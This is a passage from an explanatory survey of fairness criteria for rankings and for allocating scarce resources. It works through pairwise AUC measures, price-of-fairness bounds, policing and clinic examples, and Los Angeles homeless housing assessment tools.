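Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, arrange the possible criteria in a common framework. They differ only in which pairs they count. The last two columns apply each one to the list of six people:

| Criterion | Share that must be equal | A | B |
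|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy within groups | The group's + above its own − | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Equal accuracy across groups | The group's + above the other group's − | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Equal accuracy against everyone | The group's + above any − | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise parity | Any member above any member of the other group | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The ranking appears to favour B only under the first criterion. Equal accuracy across groups is the natural choice when the groups compete for the same places and the labels allow a fair comparison between them. On a video site, the labels may not allow this. Sports fans may rate sports videos reliably, and cooks may do the same for cooking shows, but few people can say whether a given match is better than a given recipe. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest requiring equal accuracy only within groups in such cases. Pairwise parity ignores the labels,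 which suits groups so different that any comparison of merit would be arbitrary.

Requiring each group to be ranked against everyone with equal accuracy takes less data per comparison when there are many groups, but averaging can hide a large cross-group gap. The strictest approach, used in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025), requires every within-group and cross-group AUC to be close to the overall AUC. Exact equality is rarely realistic, and *FairPOT* (2025) counts a score as fair if its xAUC gap stays within a chosen tolerance.

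Pairwise criteria also work for traits such as age, without dividing people into bands. The ranking must be equally accurate whether the older or the younger person in a pair deserves the higher place.

With three or more groups, there may be no single favoured group. In the order A, B, C, B, C, A, C, A, B, group A ranks above B in five of the nine pairs of their members, B above C in five, and C above A in five. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes such cycles and uses the largest gap between any two groups as the measure. Because such cycles can occur, an auditor should report the result for every pair of groups rather than look for one favoured group.

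### Rank equality, calibration and parity

AUC needs only a yes-or-no label, but *FARE* (Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner, 2019) compares a ranking with a complete true order. In its example, the true order of four colleges is 1, 2, 3, 4, and a model ranks them 1, 4, 2, 3. Colleges 1 and 3 belong to group A, and colleges 2 and 4 to group B. The model puts two pairs in the wrong order because it ranks college 4 above both 2 and 3.

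| Measure | Share it counts | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank equality | Mixed pairs in which the group is wrongly ahead | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Rank calibration | Pairs including the group that are in the wrong order | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Rank parity | Mixed pairs in which the group is ahead, rightly or wrongly | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

A mixed pair has one college from each group. The ranking satisfies parity but not the other two criteria.

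The names "rank calibration" and "rank equality" can mislead. Rank calibration compares the total amount of error for each group, which has little to do with calibrated probabilities. Kuhlman and colleagues note that a completely reversed ranking satisfies rank calibration, since it gets every pair wrong for both groups. Rank equality resembles the cross-group AUC but divides by all mixed pairs, including those in which the error could not happen. Suppose members of A deserve the higher place in 90 of 100 mixed pairs. A random order gets half of all pairs wrong on average, so B is wrongly ahead in 45 pairs and A in 5. The rank equality errors are then 0.45 and 0.05, although the ranking makes mistakes at the same rate in both directions. When one group usually deserves the higher place, it is better to divide each count by the number of pairs in which that error was possible.

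FARE's main practical advantage is that it shows where in the list errors occur. It calculates the measures in a window of, say, 30 positions, moves the window down by 10 and repeats. Kuhlman and colleagues used this to audit FA\*IR, the minimum-share method. In a top 100 of German credit applicants, FA\*IR reduced the average gap in rank parity between people under 25 and the rest from 0.25 to 0.03, but the average gap in rank equality rose from 0 to 0.27. In a list of 1,000 COMPAS defendants, the parity gap between racial groups fell from 0.09 to 0.02, and the equality gap rose only to 0.04.

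The audit shows that a method can satisfy parity while concentrating the displaced pairs on one group. It does not show that FA\*IR made the rankings less fair, because it treated the original scores as correct and counted any change to the order as an error. If the original scores undervalue young applicants, some of the changes counted as errors are corrections.

### Equal areas and unequal cut-offs

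AUC stands for "area under the ROC curve". This curve plots the share of people with $Y = 1$ who score above a cut-off against the share of people with $Y = 0$ who do, for every possible cut-off. Two curves with different shapes can have the same area, so equal AUCs do not guarantee equal treatment at the chosen cut-off.

*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) gives the example of a bank that lends to everyone who scores above a threshold. People who would repay are equally likely to outrank a randomly chosen defaulter whichever group they belong to. But if the bank is cautious and sets the threshold at 0.85, it rejects 30% of the people who would repay in one group and 60% in the other. These rejection rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where about 25% of the people who would default also get a loan, which the bank may not be able to afford.

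Vogel and colleagues therefore put constraints on chosen points of the curve. Let $t_\alpha$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of the people with $Y = 1$ in group $a$ exceed. The constraint requires the same share in group $b$:

$$P(S>t_\alpha\mid Y=1,\,G=b)=\alpha$$

A matching condition applies to people with $Y = 0$. Meeting both conditions at every $\alpha$ would give equalized odds at every cut-off, but this often ruins the ranking's accuracy. A bank that lends only to high scorers can instead impose the constraints at a few small values of $\alpha$. If the scores are spread fairly smoothly, the groups' error rates will also be nearly equal between those points.

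In tests on the COMPAS data, where $Y = 1$ this time means reoffending, equalizing an AUC measure removed most of the overall difference in errors. But Black defendants who did not reoffend still had slightly more errors in the top quarter of the risk scores, where a court might set its threshold for denying bail. Pointwise constraints at $\alpha = 1/8$ and $\alpha = 1/4$ made errors essentially equal between the groups throughout that region, with little loss of AUC. On US income data, equalizing the xAUC between women and men introduced a small bias against men near the top. The pointwise constraints removed this bias but reduced accuracy more noticeably.

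An organisation that knows roughly where its cut-offs will fall should use constraints of this kind. The xAUC gap is more useful as a first check, or when the whole ranking matters.

### Reordering to close the gap

A decision-maker can reduce the xAUC gap without retraining the model by merging the groups differently while keeping the order within each. Many different lists may then have no gap, and some are much better than others. The list of six people has at least two:

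| Order | xAUC(A, B) | xAUC(B, A) | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: A+, A−, B+, B+, A+, B− | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.625 |
| A+, B+, A−, B+, B−, A+ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| B+, B+, A+, A−, A+, B− | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.875 |

The last order moves the two B+ up, which closes the gap and also makes the ranking more accurate. In an example with nine people, Cui and colleagues likewise found two orders without a gap, with AUCs of 0.56 and 0.83.

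Their algorithm, xOrder, searches for a good way to merge the two groups' queues. It builds the list from the top, adding the next person from one queue or the other. For each combination of numbers taken from the two queues, the last person added could have come from either queue, and xOrder keeps whichever option has the higher AUC minus a penalty for the gap. A stronger penalty gives a smaller gap. To rank new people, xOrder converts the merged order into adjusted scores for one group, which works only if the new people resemble those in the original data.

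Kallus and Zhou tried a simpler correction, which applies an increasing function to one group's scores. On the recidivism data, it raised the xAUC for Black non-reoffenders from 0.604 to 0.724 and lowered it for white non-reoffenders from 0.813 to 0.716. The overall AUC fell only slightly, from 0.743 to 0.730, but the correction closed almost half of the gap by ranking white non-reoffenders less accurately. Kallus and Zhou offer it as an illustration and doubt that adjusting risk scores is always appropriate. One reason for caution is that an adjusted score is no longer a probability that a judge or doctor can use.

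Merging also doesn't correct any errors within a group. In the best order above, one A+ is still ranked below the A−, and only a better model can fix that.

### Depending on the labels

All these measures except parity assume the recorded $Y$ is correct. In the list of six, xAUC(B, A) is 0 only because the A− in second place is recorded as $Y = 0$. If its true label were $Y = 1$, there would be no error against B.

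A larger dataset reduces the effect of isolated labelling mistakes but not of systematic ones. If the police catch a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, a larger share of white reoffenders are recorded as not having reoffended, and the analysis counts their favourable ranks as correct. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how ProPublica had assembled the much-studied COMPAS files on reoffending within two years. As when medical costs stand in for health needs, the auditor has to check how well the recorded outcome matches the real one before interpreting a gap between groups.

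On websites, the labels are often clicks, which depend on what the site showed. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem on a large recommender system. For a small share of requests, they placed two randomly chosen relevant items in the second and third positions, in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. They compared only items that held users' interest equally after the click, so that the measure would not reward clickbait.

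### Why pairwise and exposure measures disagree

Pairwise measures count putting the items at positions 99 and 100 in the wrong order as heavily as doing so at positions 1 and 2. Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023), in *Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps*, point out that this assumes users look at every position. That is reasonable for a list that determines every college's funding, but not for search results.

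Beutel and colleagues proved that if clicked items from two groups outrank other items equally often, those clicked items also have the same average position in both groups. Groups with the same average position can still receive different exposure. Suppose that in lists of nine, group A's clicked items appear in first place half the time and in last place half the time, while group B's always appear in fifth. On average, each group's clicked items outrank half of the other items in their lists. With logarithmic position weights, A's average exposure is 0.65 and B's is 0.39.

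xAUC and exposure can also disagree when people are equally qualified. Suppose a list ranks three qualified men first, then three qualified women, then everyone who is unqualified. Every qualified person ranks above every unqualified one, so both xAUC values are 1. But the women get 45% less exposure than the men, as with the six job applicants sorted by score. The more people count as equally qualified, the more a ranking can favour one group without making any pairwise errors.

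Fabris and colleagues propose a measure that deals with both problems. For each member of a group, it adds up the members of the other group who are unjustly ranked above them, weighting each by how likely users are to see that position. Someone of equal merit ranked above them counts as a partial injustice, with a weight between 0 and 1 that the auditor chooses. With this weight set to 0.5, the list above scores 3.2 for the women before normalisation and 0 for the men.

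The measures can also conflict in the other direction. Beutel and colleagues studied a group that made up about 0.2% of the items on their recommender system. When an item from this group competed with one from outside it, the system put the group's item first about as often as users preferred it, so in that sense the group's exposure matched demand. But a clicked item from outside the group was 35.6% more likely to outrank an unclicked item from the group than a clicked item from the group was to outrank an unclicked item from outside it. The system had ranked the group lower as a whole because users clicked on it less often, so even users who wanted its items tended to see them lower.

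Training the model with a penalty for this difference reduced it to 2.6%, and overall user engagement did not change in most live experiments. The group's items then came first more often than users preferred them, so exposure no longer matched demand. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the site wants to protect the group's average share of attention, as proportional exposure does, or the individual items that users want, as cross-group accuracy does.

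## Dividing a fixed number of places between groups

When an organisation has a fixed number of places, the order of a list matters only because it determines who gets a place. How many places each group should receive depends on how much need each group has and how well the organisation can find the people in need.

### Equal chances for people in need

Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, adapt equal opportunity to this task. In each period, $c_i$ people in group $i$ need the resource, and this number varies. If the group gets $v_i$ units, $d(v_i,c_i)$ of them reach someone in need. The chance that a person in need gets a unit is then

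$$f_i(v_i)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d(v_i,c_i)}{c_i}\right]$$

An allocation is $\alpha$-fair if no two groups' chances differ by more than $\alpha$.

The function $d$ describes how well the organisation can find people in need, and the paper considers two extremes. Under "precision" discovery, every unit reaches someone in need until nobody in need is left. Under "random" discovery, units go to members of the group at random.

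Suppose a health service can make 60 home visits to two districts with 1,000 residents each. In the north 80 people need a visit, and in the south 40 do. Exact equal opportunity gives:

| | Visits to the north | Visits to the south | Chance for a person in need | People in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses know who needs a visit | 40 | 20 | 50% in each district | 60 |
| Nurses choose residents at random | 30 | 30 | 3% in each district | 3.6 |

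If nurses choose at random, equal opportunity is the same as demographic parity, because people in need have the same chance of a visit as everyone else in their group. An organisation that cannot tell who is in need therefore gains nothing by choosing one criterion over the other.

The price of fairness also depends on $d$. When nurses know who needs a visit, the price is 1, meaning no loss, because all 60 visits reach someone in need. When they choose at random, sending every visit north would reach 4.8 people, so the price is 1.33. Elzayn and colleagues proved that under random discovery the price can be as high as the total population divided by the size of the group with the highest rate of need. This maximum is 2 for these districts and 10 for ten districts of equal size.

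The definition does not restrict how the organisation treats people who do not need the resource. This matters little for home visits, but the paper's main application is policing, where the units are officers and the people to reach are offenders. Giving offenders equal chances of arrest does not limit how often officers stop innocent residents, who are in the same position as the honest benefit claimants discussed earlier.

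### Learning about need only by meeting it

Many organisations observe need only where they send the resource. Suppose a district has 15 officers, and each can deal with one crime. If they record 12 crimes, the record is complete, but if they record 15, there were at least 15 and possibly more. Statisticians call the second record censored.

Treating censored records as true counts can perpetuate a mistaken allocation. Suppose two districts each have 20 crimes a day, and one gets 15 officers while the other gets 5. If the records show 15 crimes and 5 crimes, a planner who assigns officers in proportion to recorded crime will keep the same split indefinitely. Elzayn and colleagues cite work by Lum and Isaac, who showed that policing software trained on past arrests can create this kind of feedback loop, and that it mainly led to too much policing of poor and minority areas.

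A planner could escape the loop by sending nearly all officers to each district in turn until the counts are complete. This would be absurd in practice, but Elzayn and colleagues proved that a planner who knows nothing about how need varies must do something like it to guarantee near-exact fairness. Suppose that just under 500 people in a group of 1,000 are in need on the worst days in one scenario, while all 1,000 are in need on those days in another, and all other days are the same. The chance of being served differs between the scenarios, but the planner can tell them apart only by sending at least 500 units to the group often enough to catch a bad day. The proof covers only very strict fairness, with a permitted gap below 0.05 percentage points for a group of this size. It does not rule out learning a roughly fair allocation by less extreme methods.

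The problem becomes much easier if the planner can assume a form for the distribution of need. The paper uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. Its mean determines everything else about it, including how often very bad days occur. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Divide the units equally on the first day.
2. For each group, find the mean that makes the records so far most likely, treating a day when every unit was busy as "at least this many".
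3. Using these estimates, calculate the fair allocation that is expected to reach the most people, and apply it the next day.
4. If that allocation would give some group nothing, repeat the previous day's allocation, because a group without units produces no records.

The researchers proved that this converges to the best fair allocation if need follows Poisson distributions. They also tested it on crimes reported in 21 Philadelphia police districts from 2006 to 2016. The city averaged 564 reported crimes a day, including 44 in one district and 11 in another. In a simulation of 2,000 days with 500 officers and a permitted gap of 5 percentage points, the allocation settled well before the end. The number of crimes caught settled sooner than the gap between districts.

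The algorithm underestimated crime in every district, but its estimates were almost perfectly correlated with the true averages (0.9975). Such errors hardly affect how to divide officers between districts, although they would mislead a city deciding how many officers to hire.

In these data, requiring fairness caused no loss when the permitted gap was 10 percentage points with 50 officers, or 4 points with 400 officers. With smaller permitted gaps, the loss could rise sharply, and sometimes no fair allocation existed because officers can only be assigned in whole numbers.

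The experiment is better evidence for the learning method than for its use in policing. It treats reported crimes as all crimes, assumes that every officer catches an offender if there is one left to catch, and ignores any effect of patrols on crime. Services that people apply to, such as clinics, also have a simpler remedy than an algorithm, because they can have complete counts from the start by recording everyone they turn away.

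### When need varies from day to day

The planners that Donahue and Kleinberg consider, like the committee with two generators, know how need varies but not what a given day will bring. They also change the definition of a person's chance. Instead of averaging the daily chances, they divide the expected number of people served by the expected number in need:

$$q_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(v_i,C_i)]}{\mathbb{E}[C_i]}$$

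Suppose a clinic has two appointments a day. On half of all days two people need one, and on the other half 20 do. The chance of getting an appointment, averaged over days, is 55%. But over one quiet day and one busy day, only 4 of 22 people get an appointment, which is 18%. The second figure describes patients' experience better, because most of them fall ill on busy days.

Fairness conflicts with full use of the resource when one group's need is rare but large. Suppose all 10 houses in a village lose power together with probability 0.5, and all 100 houses in a town lose power together with probability 0.05. If planners have ten generators and send them all to the village, they serve five houses on average. To give houses that lose power the same chance of getting a generator in both places, planners must send an average of 0.91 generators to the village and 9.09 to the town, which they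 can do with a lottery. This serves only 0.91 houses on average, so the price of fairness, which is the ratio of the two averages, is 5.5. Donahue and Kleinberg use similar examples to show that the price of exact fairness can be arbitrarily high, even if the fair planners get several times as many units.

Their other bounds are more encouraging. In this table, "shares" means that planners can split units or allocate them by lottery:

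| Type of allocation | How need varies | Highest possible price |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units, gap up to α | Any | No limit |
| Shares, no gap | Any | No limit |
| Shares, gap up to α | Any | 1/α |
| Shares, no gap | Exponential, or Weibull with the same shape in every group | 1 |
| Shares, any permitted gap | Power law, two groups | 3 |

When units cannot be divided and there are fewer units than groups, at least one group gets nothing. No other group's chance may then exceed $\alpha$, so many units may have to stay unused.

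The proof of the $1/\alpha$ bound starts from the allocation that serves the most people and cuts the units of every group whose chance exceeds $\alpha$ until its chance is exactly $\alpha$. All chances then lie between 0 and $\alpha$, so the allocation is fair, and each group still has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its original number of people served. Planners can then hand out the spare units without breaking the criterion or serving fewer people. The bound is weak for strict fairness, since a permitted gap of 0.1 guarantees only a tenth of the maximum number served.

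A fair split serves as many people as any other when the distribution of need has the same shape in every group and differs only in scale. Suppose need follows exponential distributions with averages of 30 and 10, and there are 20 units. The split that serves the most people is 15 and 5, in proportion to average need, and it gives everyone in need a 39% chance of getting a unit. Power-law distributions allow more extreme surges in need, and their upper bound on the price of fairness rises with the number of groups. But when Donahue and Kleinberg calculated the price of fairness directly for a range of power laws, it was often only about 1.1.

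Dividing units in proportion to average need also works well in many other cases. *Fair Resource Allocation for Demands with Sharp Lower Tail Inequalities* (Mettanant and Fakcharoenphol, 2021) showed that it is enough for need to be close to or above its average on most days. For example, if need in every group falls more than 10% below its average on at most 5% of days, the groups' chances of getting a unit differ by at most 15 percentage points and the price of fairness is at most 1.18. If people come to need the resource independently of each other, the paper's formula guarantees that this condition holds once each group has about 600 people in need on average.

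Rare emergencies do not meet this condition. In the power-cut example, average need is the same in both places, so the rule sends five generators to each. A house without power then has a 50% chance of getting a generator in the village and a 5% chance in the town. Planners who face such surges may do better to keep some generators in reserve until after the storm, but the model does not allow this.

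Jo and colleagues point out that both this work and that of Elzayn and colleagues cover only one idea of fairness, so neither addresses whether equal access also leads to equal results.

### Treating groups as claimants

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) uses donated kidneys as an example of a resource divided between competing claimants. In 2021, 43,617 new patients joined the US waiting list, and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. Choosing the patients who would gain the most years of healthy life would disadvantage groups that gain less from a transplant.

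Two of the most widely used criteria are:

- Max-min fairness: make the smallest benefit that any claimant receives as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. One can apply the same idea to waiting times.
- Proportional fairness: make the product of the claimants' benefits, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms, as large as possible. Under this criterion, no change can bring percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. For example, it rules out a change that gives one claimant 10% more and another 20% less.

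Proportional fairness extends John Nash's solution for two people who bargain over a shared gain. Cao and colleagues proved that if two claimants would each get the same benefit from having the whole resource, proportional fairness reduces the total benefit by at most 6.7%. The largest possible total is then at most 1.07 times the total under proportional fairness. This limit rises when the claimants' maximum benefits differ, and is highest when one claimant could gain a great deal and the others very little. One can rescale the benefits to make the maximums equal if the benefits only express preferences, but rescaling would hide a real difference if they count people served or years of life.

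Bachmat and Livni Navon apply both criteria to groups of people. A group's benefit $u_i$ is the number of its members in need who get a place, divided by the size of the group. For proportional fairness, they also weight each group by its share of the population, $w_i$, and maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\log u_i$$

The weights ensure that splitting a group into two random halves does not change the result.

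Equal opportunity and max-min fairness coincide when the groups have equal base rates, every group can benefit from more places, there are places for fewer than half the population, and the organisation is free to move places between groups, by lottery if necessary. The choice between the two criteria matters most when base rates differ.

In the example of home visits to the two districts, equal opportunity gives the north 40 visits and the south 20 when nurses know who needs a visit. Max-min fairness gives each district 30, because it equalises the number of people reached per resident. A person in need then has a 38% chance of a visit in the north and a 75% chance in the south. If a district's benefit is instead measured as the share of its need that the service meets, max-min fairness also gives 40 and 20.

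Changing the measure in this way does not change the allocation under proportional fairness, which gives each district 30 visits in both cases. Doubling one district's benefit doubles the product of the districts' benefits for every allocation, so the same allocation still has the largest product. To make visits proportional to need, a service should instead weight each district by its share of the people in need, which gives 40 and 20 visits here.

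### When the model finds need in only one group

So far, we have assumed that the organisation is equally good at finding need in every group. Bachmat and Livni Navon study what happens to each criterion when it is better at this for some groups than for others. This can happen with grant applications, for example, because newly appointed academics have shorter records than established ones.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, of whom 100 in each group are in need, and there are 100 places. A model picks out 100 people in A, of whom 80 are in need. It has no useful information about B, so everyone in B gets a score of 0.1. "Achievable" equal opportunity is a new criterion explained below:

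| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | People in need reached in A | People in need reached in B | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by score | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity or max-min fairness | 11.1 | 88.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 4.5 |
| Equal shares, proportional fairness or achievable equal opportunity | 50 | 50 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 1.8 |

Sorting gives B no places, although B has as much need as A. Equal opportunity gives B most of the places. A place in A reaches someone in need 80% of the time, compared with 10% in B, so B must get eight times as many places as A for people in need to have the same chance of getting one in either group. About 80 of B's 89 places then go to people who are not in need.

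Bachmat and Livni Navon proved a general version of this result. Suppose that, for every score above some level, a larger share of A than of B scores higher, and places are so scarce that only people above that level get one. Then max-min fairness gives places to at least as large a share of B as of A. Equal opportunity does the same if base rates are equal. Both criteria are therefore stricter than demographic parity here, although people usually consider equal opportunity the milder choice.

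There is no limit to the factor by which equal opportunity can reduce the number of people in need who get a place. If A and B each had 10,000 people but still only 100 in need, a place in B would reach someone in need 1% of the time. Equal opportunity would then give B about 99 of the 100 places and reach two people in need instead of 80. Equal shares would still reach about 40.

The effect is smaller when the model has some information about both groups. In one of the paper's simulations, the groups had equal base rates, but one group's scores had ten times the variance. With places for 1% of the population, sorting gave that group every place. Proportional fairness gave it about half, at a price of 1.2, and equal opportunity gave it just over a quarter, at a price of about 1.5. In another simulation, with places for 15% of the population and a higher average score in one group, the price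 was only 1.04 for proportional fairness and 1.08 for max-min fairness. Organisations with very few places therefore have the most reason to calculate the price before choosing a criterion.

### Two criteria with a limited price

Proportional fairness costs less because it also rewards reaching more people. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that the quantity it maximises equals

$$\log(\text{people in need reached per member of the population})-D_{KL}$$

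Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups' shares of the population and their shares of the people reached. It is zero when these shares match, as they do under max-min fairness if every group can benefit from more places.

Because of the logarithm, the penalty is equivalent to dividing the total number of people reached. With equal shares, 40 of the 45 people reached are in A, so the total is divided by 1.59, which leaves 28.3. Equal opportunity has no penalty but reaches only 17.8, so equal shares ranks higher under proportional fairness.

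For two groups of equal size and a calibrated model, proportional fairness always reaches at least half as many people in need as sorting does. The guarantee is weaker if sorting favours a small group. If that group makes up a tenth of the population, proportional fairness may reach only a tenth as many people in need as sorting does.

Achievable equal opportunity keeps the form of equal opportunity but changes the denominator. For each group, one calculates how many people in need the organisation could reach if that group got every place. The criterion then requires this ratio to be the same in every group:

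$$\frac{\text{people in need reached in the group}}{\text{people in need reached if the group got every place}}$$

In the example, 100 places could reach 80 people in need if they all went to A, or 10 if they all went to B. Giving each group 50 places reaches half of the achievable number in both. The reasoning is that people the organisation could not have found under any allocation should not affect how it divides the places. The criterion resembles the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory, which Cao and colleagues describe as giving two claimants the same fraction of their maximum benefits and making that fraction as large as possible.

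The price of fairness for achievable equal opportunity is at most the number of groups, so the guarantee is much weaker for ten groups than for two. Suppose there are 100 places and ten groups of 1,000 people. Everyone in one group has a 50% chance of being in need, and everyone in the others has a 1% chance. Sorting people by their chance of being in need gives all 100 places to the first group and reaches 50 people in need on average. Achievable equal opportunity gives each group ten places and reaches 5.9 on average, so the price is 50/5.9, or about 8.5. Proportional fairness gives the same result here.

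The two criteria agree with equal shares in these examples because each extra place in a group does as much good as the last. They separate once the organisation has enough places to run out of people it can easily find. With 200 places for the original groups A and B, the results are:

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | People in need reached | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, equal shares or proportional fairness | 100 | 100 | 90 | 1 |
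| Achievable equal opportunity | 67.9 | 132.1 | 67.5 | 1.33 |
| Equal opportunity | 22.2 | 177.8 | 35.6 | 2.5 |

Proportional fairness now leaves the total unchanged, because sorting also selects people from B after the 100 people the model found in A. Achievable equal opportunity reduces the total by a quarter. This criterion becomes stricter as the number of places grows, and it is identical to ordinary equal opportunity when there is a place for everyone. An organisation whose capacity is likely to grow should therefore check what the criterion will require later.

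### A weaker criterion or better information?

The case for a weaker criterion is strong if people need help now. In the 100-place example, moving from equal shares to equal opportunity helps about 4 more people in need in group B but 31 fewer in group A. Few people in B would think this a good way to make up for the model's poorer predictions about them.

However, equal shares still leave a person in need with a 40% chance in A and a 5% chance in B. An organisation that chooses this rule accepts a gap of 35 percentage points and should publish that figure. "Achievable" equal opportunity can also hide the gap, because both groups reach exactly half of what is achievable. The less the organisation finds out about B, the less it counts as achievable there, so it can meet the criterion without collecting better data. Under ordinary equal opportunity, the organisation does worse when it knows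 less about B, which gives it a reason to learn more.

Better information can achieve more than a weaker criterion. Suppose a survey in B finds 100 people of whom 40 are in need, which is half as accurate as the model is in A:

| Rule, with 100 places | Reached before the survey | Reached after the survey | Of these, in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by score | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 17.8 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
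| Equal shares | 45 | 60 | 20 |

After the survey, full equal opportunity reaches more people than equal shares did before it. Even if the survey used up 15 of the 100 places, equal opportunity would reach 45 people, with equal chances in both groups. If the model became as accurate in B as in A, an equal split would reach 80 people, so fairness would not reduce the number reached.

But information does not help B without a fairness criterion. Sorting by score still gives every place to A after the survey, because the people it found in B have lower scores. An organisation that plans to improve its data before considering fairness may leave B with nothing for years.

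Giving out places can also produce information. If 50 places go to random members of B, the organisation will find about five people who are in need and 45 who are not, and the model can learn from both. The Philadelphia algorithm never leaves a district without officers for the same reason. Learning this way is slow, and it works only if the records contain something that distinguishes people in need. If people in B rarely see a doctor, their medical records may contain little useful information however many places the organisation gives them, and a survey or an open application process will help more.

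In most cases, a sensible policy is to adopt equal shares or proportional fairness for now, use some of the capacity to find need in B, and move towards equal opportunity as the loss from imposing it shrinks. Sometimes surveys can't make need or promise easier to predict, as with researchers at the start of their careers. Using the weaker criterion is then a lasting choice about who loses out because of the uncertainty, and the organisation has to defend it as such.

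Either way, some places or checks in B should go to people chosen at random. The example assumes that 100 people in B are in need, but an organisation that has never looked there would not know this number and so could not calculate the gap.

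## Equal access to a resource against equal results from it

An organisation can give every group the same chance of a place and still leave one group worse off, because that group may start in a worse position or benefit less from a place.

### Four stages in Los Angeles

Jo and colleagues divide the allocation of housing to homeless people in Los Angeles into four stages:

1. Assessment. A survey produces the person's vulnerability score.
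2. Recommendation. A case manager recommends permanent supportive housing, for people with severe needs, or rapid re-housing, for people with moderate needs.
3. Allocation. The person gets the recommended housing, something else or nothing. This depends on what is available and sometimes on whether a landlord agrees.
4. Outcome. The agency checks whether the person becomes homeless again, for instance within two years.

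In 2018, a committee of the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority reported that Black people seemed to get housing at the same rate as white people but became homeless again more often. An audit that measured only who got housing would have missed this difference.

Jo and colleagues propose criteria for the last three stages. In the table, $R$ is the help that the case manager recommends, $H$ is the help that the person gets, and $O = 1$ means a good outcome:

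| Stage | Criterion | Probability that must be equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Demographic parity | $P(R=r \mid G=g)$ |
| Allocation | Demographic parity | $P(H=h \mid G=g)$ |
| Allocation | Faithfulness | $P(H=h \mid R=r,\,G=g)$ |
| Outcome | Demographic parity | $P(O=1 \mid G=g)$ |

Each criterion also has a conditional version that compares only people with the same value of a relevant characteristic, such as the vulnerability score. Without this condition, an agency could satisfy demographic parity by housing the least vulnerable people in every group.

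Faithfulness compares how often people in each group get what their case manager recommended. Caseworkers told researchers that many Black clients were recommended for housing but could not find a landlord willing to accept them.

Two groups can have equal faithfulness overall and still be treated unequally. Suppose case managers recommend supportive housing to 100 people in each group. In group A, 16 of 20 highly vulnerable people and 32 of 80 others get it. In group B, 36 of 60 highly vulnerable people and 12 of 40 others do. Faithfulness holds overall because 48 people in each group get the recommended housing. The conditional version would detect that highly vulnerable people have an 80% chance in A but a 60% chance in B, and that the others have chances of 40% and 30%.

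Administrative rules can also create a gap between recommendation and allocation. Under the Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023), the agency first invites 100 eligible people to apply for a new building with 50 units, and applications are processed in the order they arrive. If members of one group take longer to receive the invitation or complete the application, they will get fewer units even if the agency invites both groups at equal rates.

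### The vulnerability score and its replacement

For years, Los Angeles assessed single adults with a survey called the VI-SPDAT. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR, 2023), a three-year research project, compared 71,747 assessments from 2015 to 2018 with county records of what happened to people over the next two years. An advisory board, most of whose members had been homeless, helped decide which adverse events to count: emergency or inpatient hospital care, a mental health crisis, jail or probation, a substance use diagnosis, and death.

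| | VI-SPDAT | Revised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35 | 19 |
| AUC (0.5 is no better than chance) | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Highest-scoring tenth who had an adverse event | 49% | 57% |
| Risk score gap, Black and white people | 5.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Risk score gap, Latino and white people | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |

The last two rows show how much lower the average predicted risk was for Black or Latino people than for white people, among those who went on to have an adverse event. This is a graded version of equal opportunity. Reducing the gaps lowered accuracy somewhat, and a version designed only for accuracy reached a higher AUC of 0.64. A model that also used people's past contact with county services reached 0.83, so the survey captures only a small part of what the county's records can predict.

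The choice of target can introduce bias, as with medical costs, because most of these events enter the records only when someone uses a county service or the police arrest them. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) raises a similar concern about another model for Los Angeles County, because few homeless people use county services. In the revised tool, a recent detention of more than 24 hours adds five points, more than any other answer.

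The system has also changed how it uses the score. A VI-SPDAT score of 8 or more used to give priority for supportive housing, but over 60% of people assessed scored that high, and there was housing for only a small fraction of them. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) points out that such thresholds ignore how many people arrive. CESTTRR recommended giving priority to people with at least 17 points on the revised tool, about 5% of those assessed, without making anyone else ineligible. The gains in accuracy and fairness shrank below 17 points.

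The 2023 guidance made the score one factor among several. An adult needed identity documents on file and either at least 8 points on the old survey or a referral from a case conference. Staff then gave priority mainly to people who had been homeless or enrolled in a programme the longest.

Two years later, a Los Angeles City Council motion (2025) objected that units often stood empty while people with high scores waited for paperwork and lower-scoring people who were ready to move in were ineligible. In December, the council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025) supported a request for evidence on whether recently lowering the score threshold had filled units faster.

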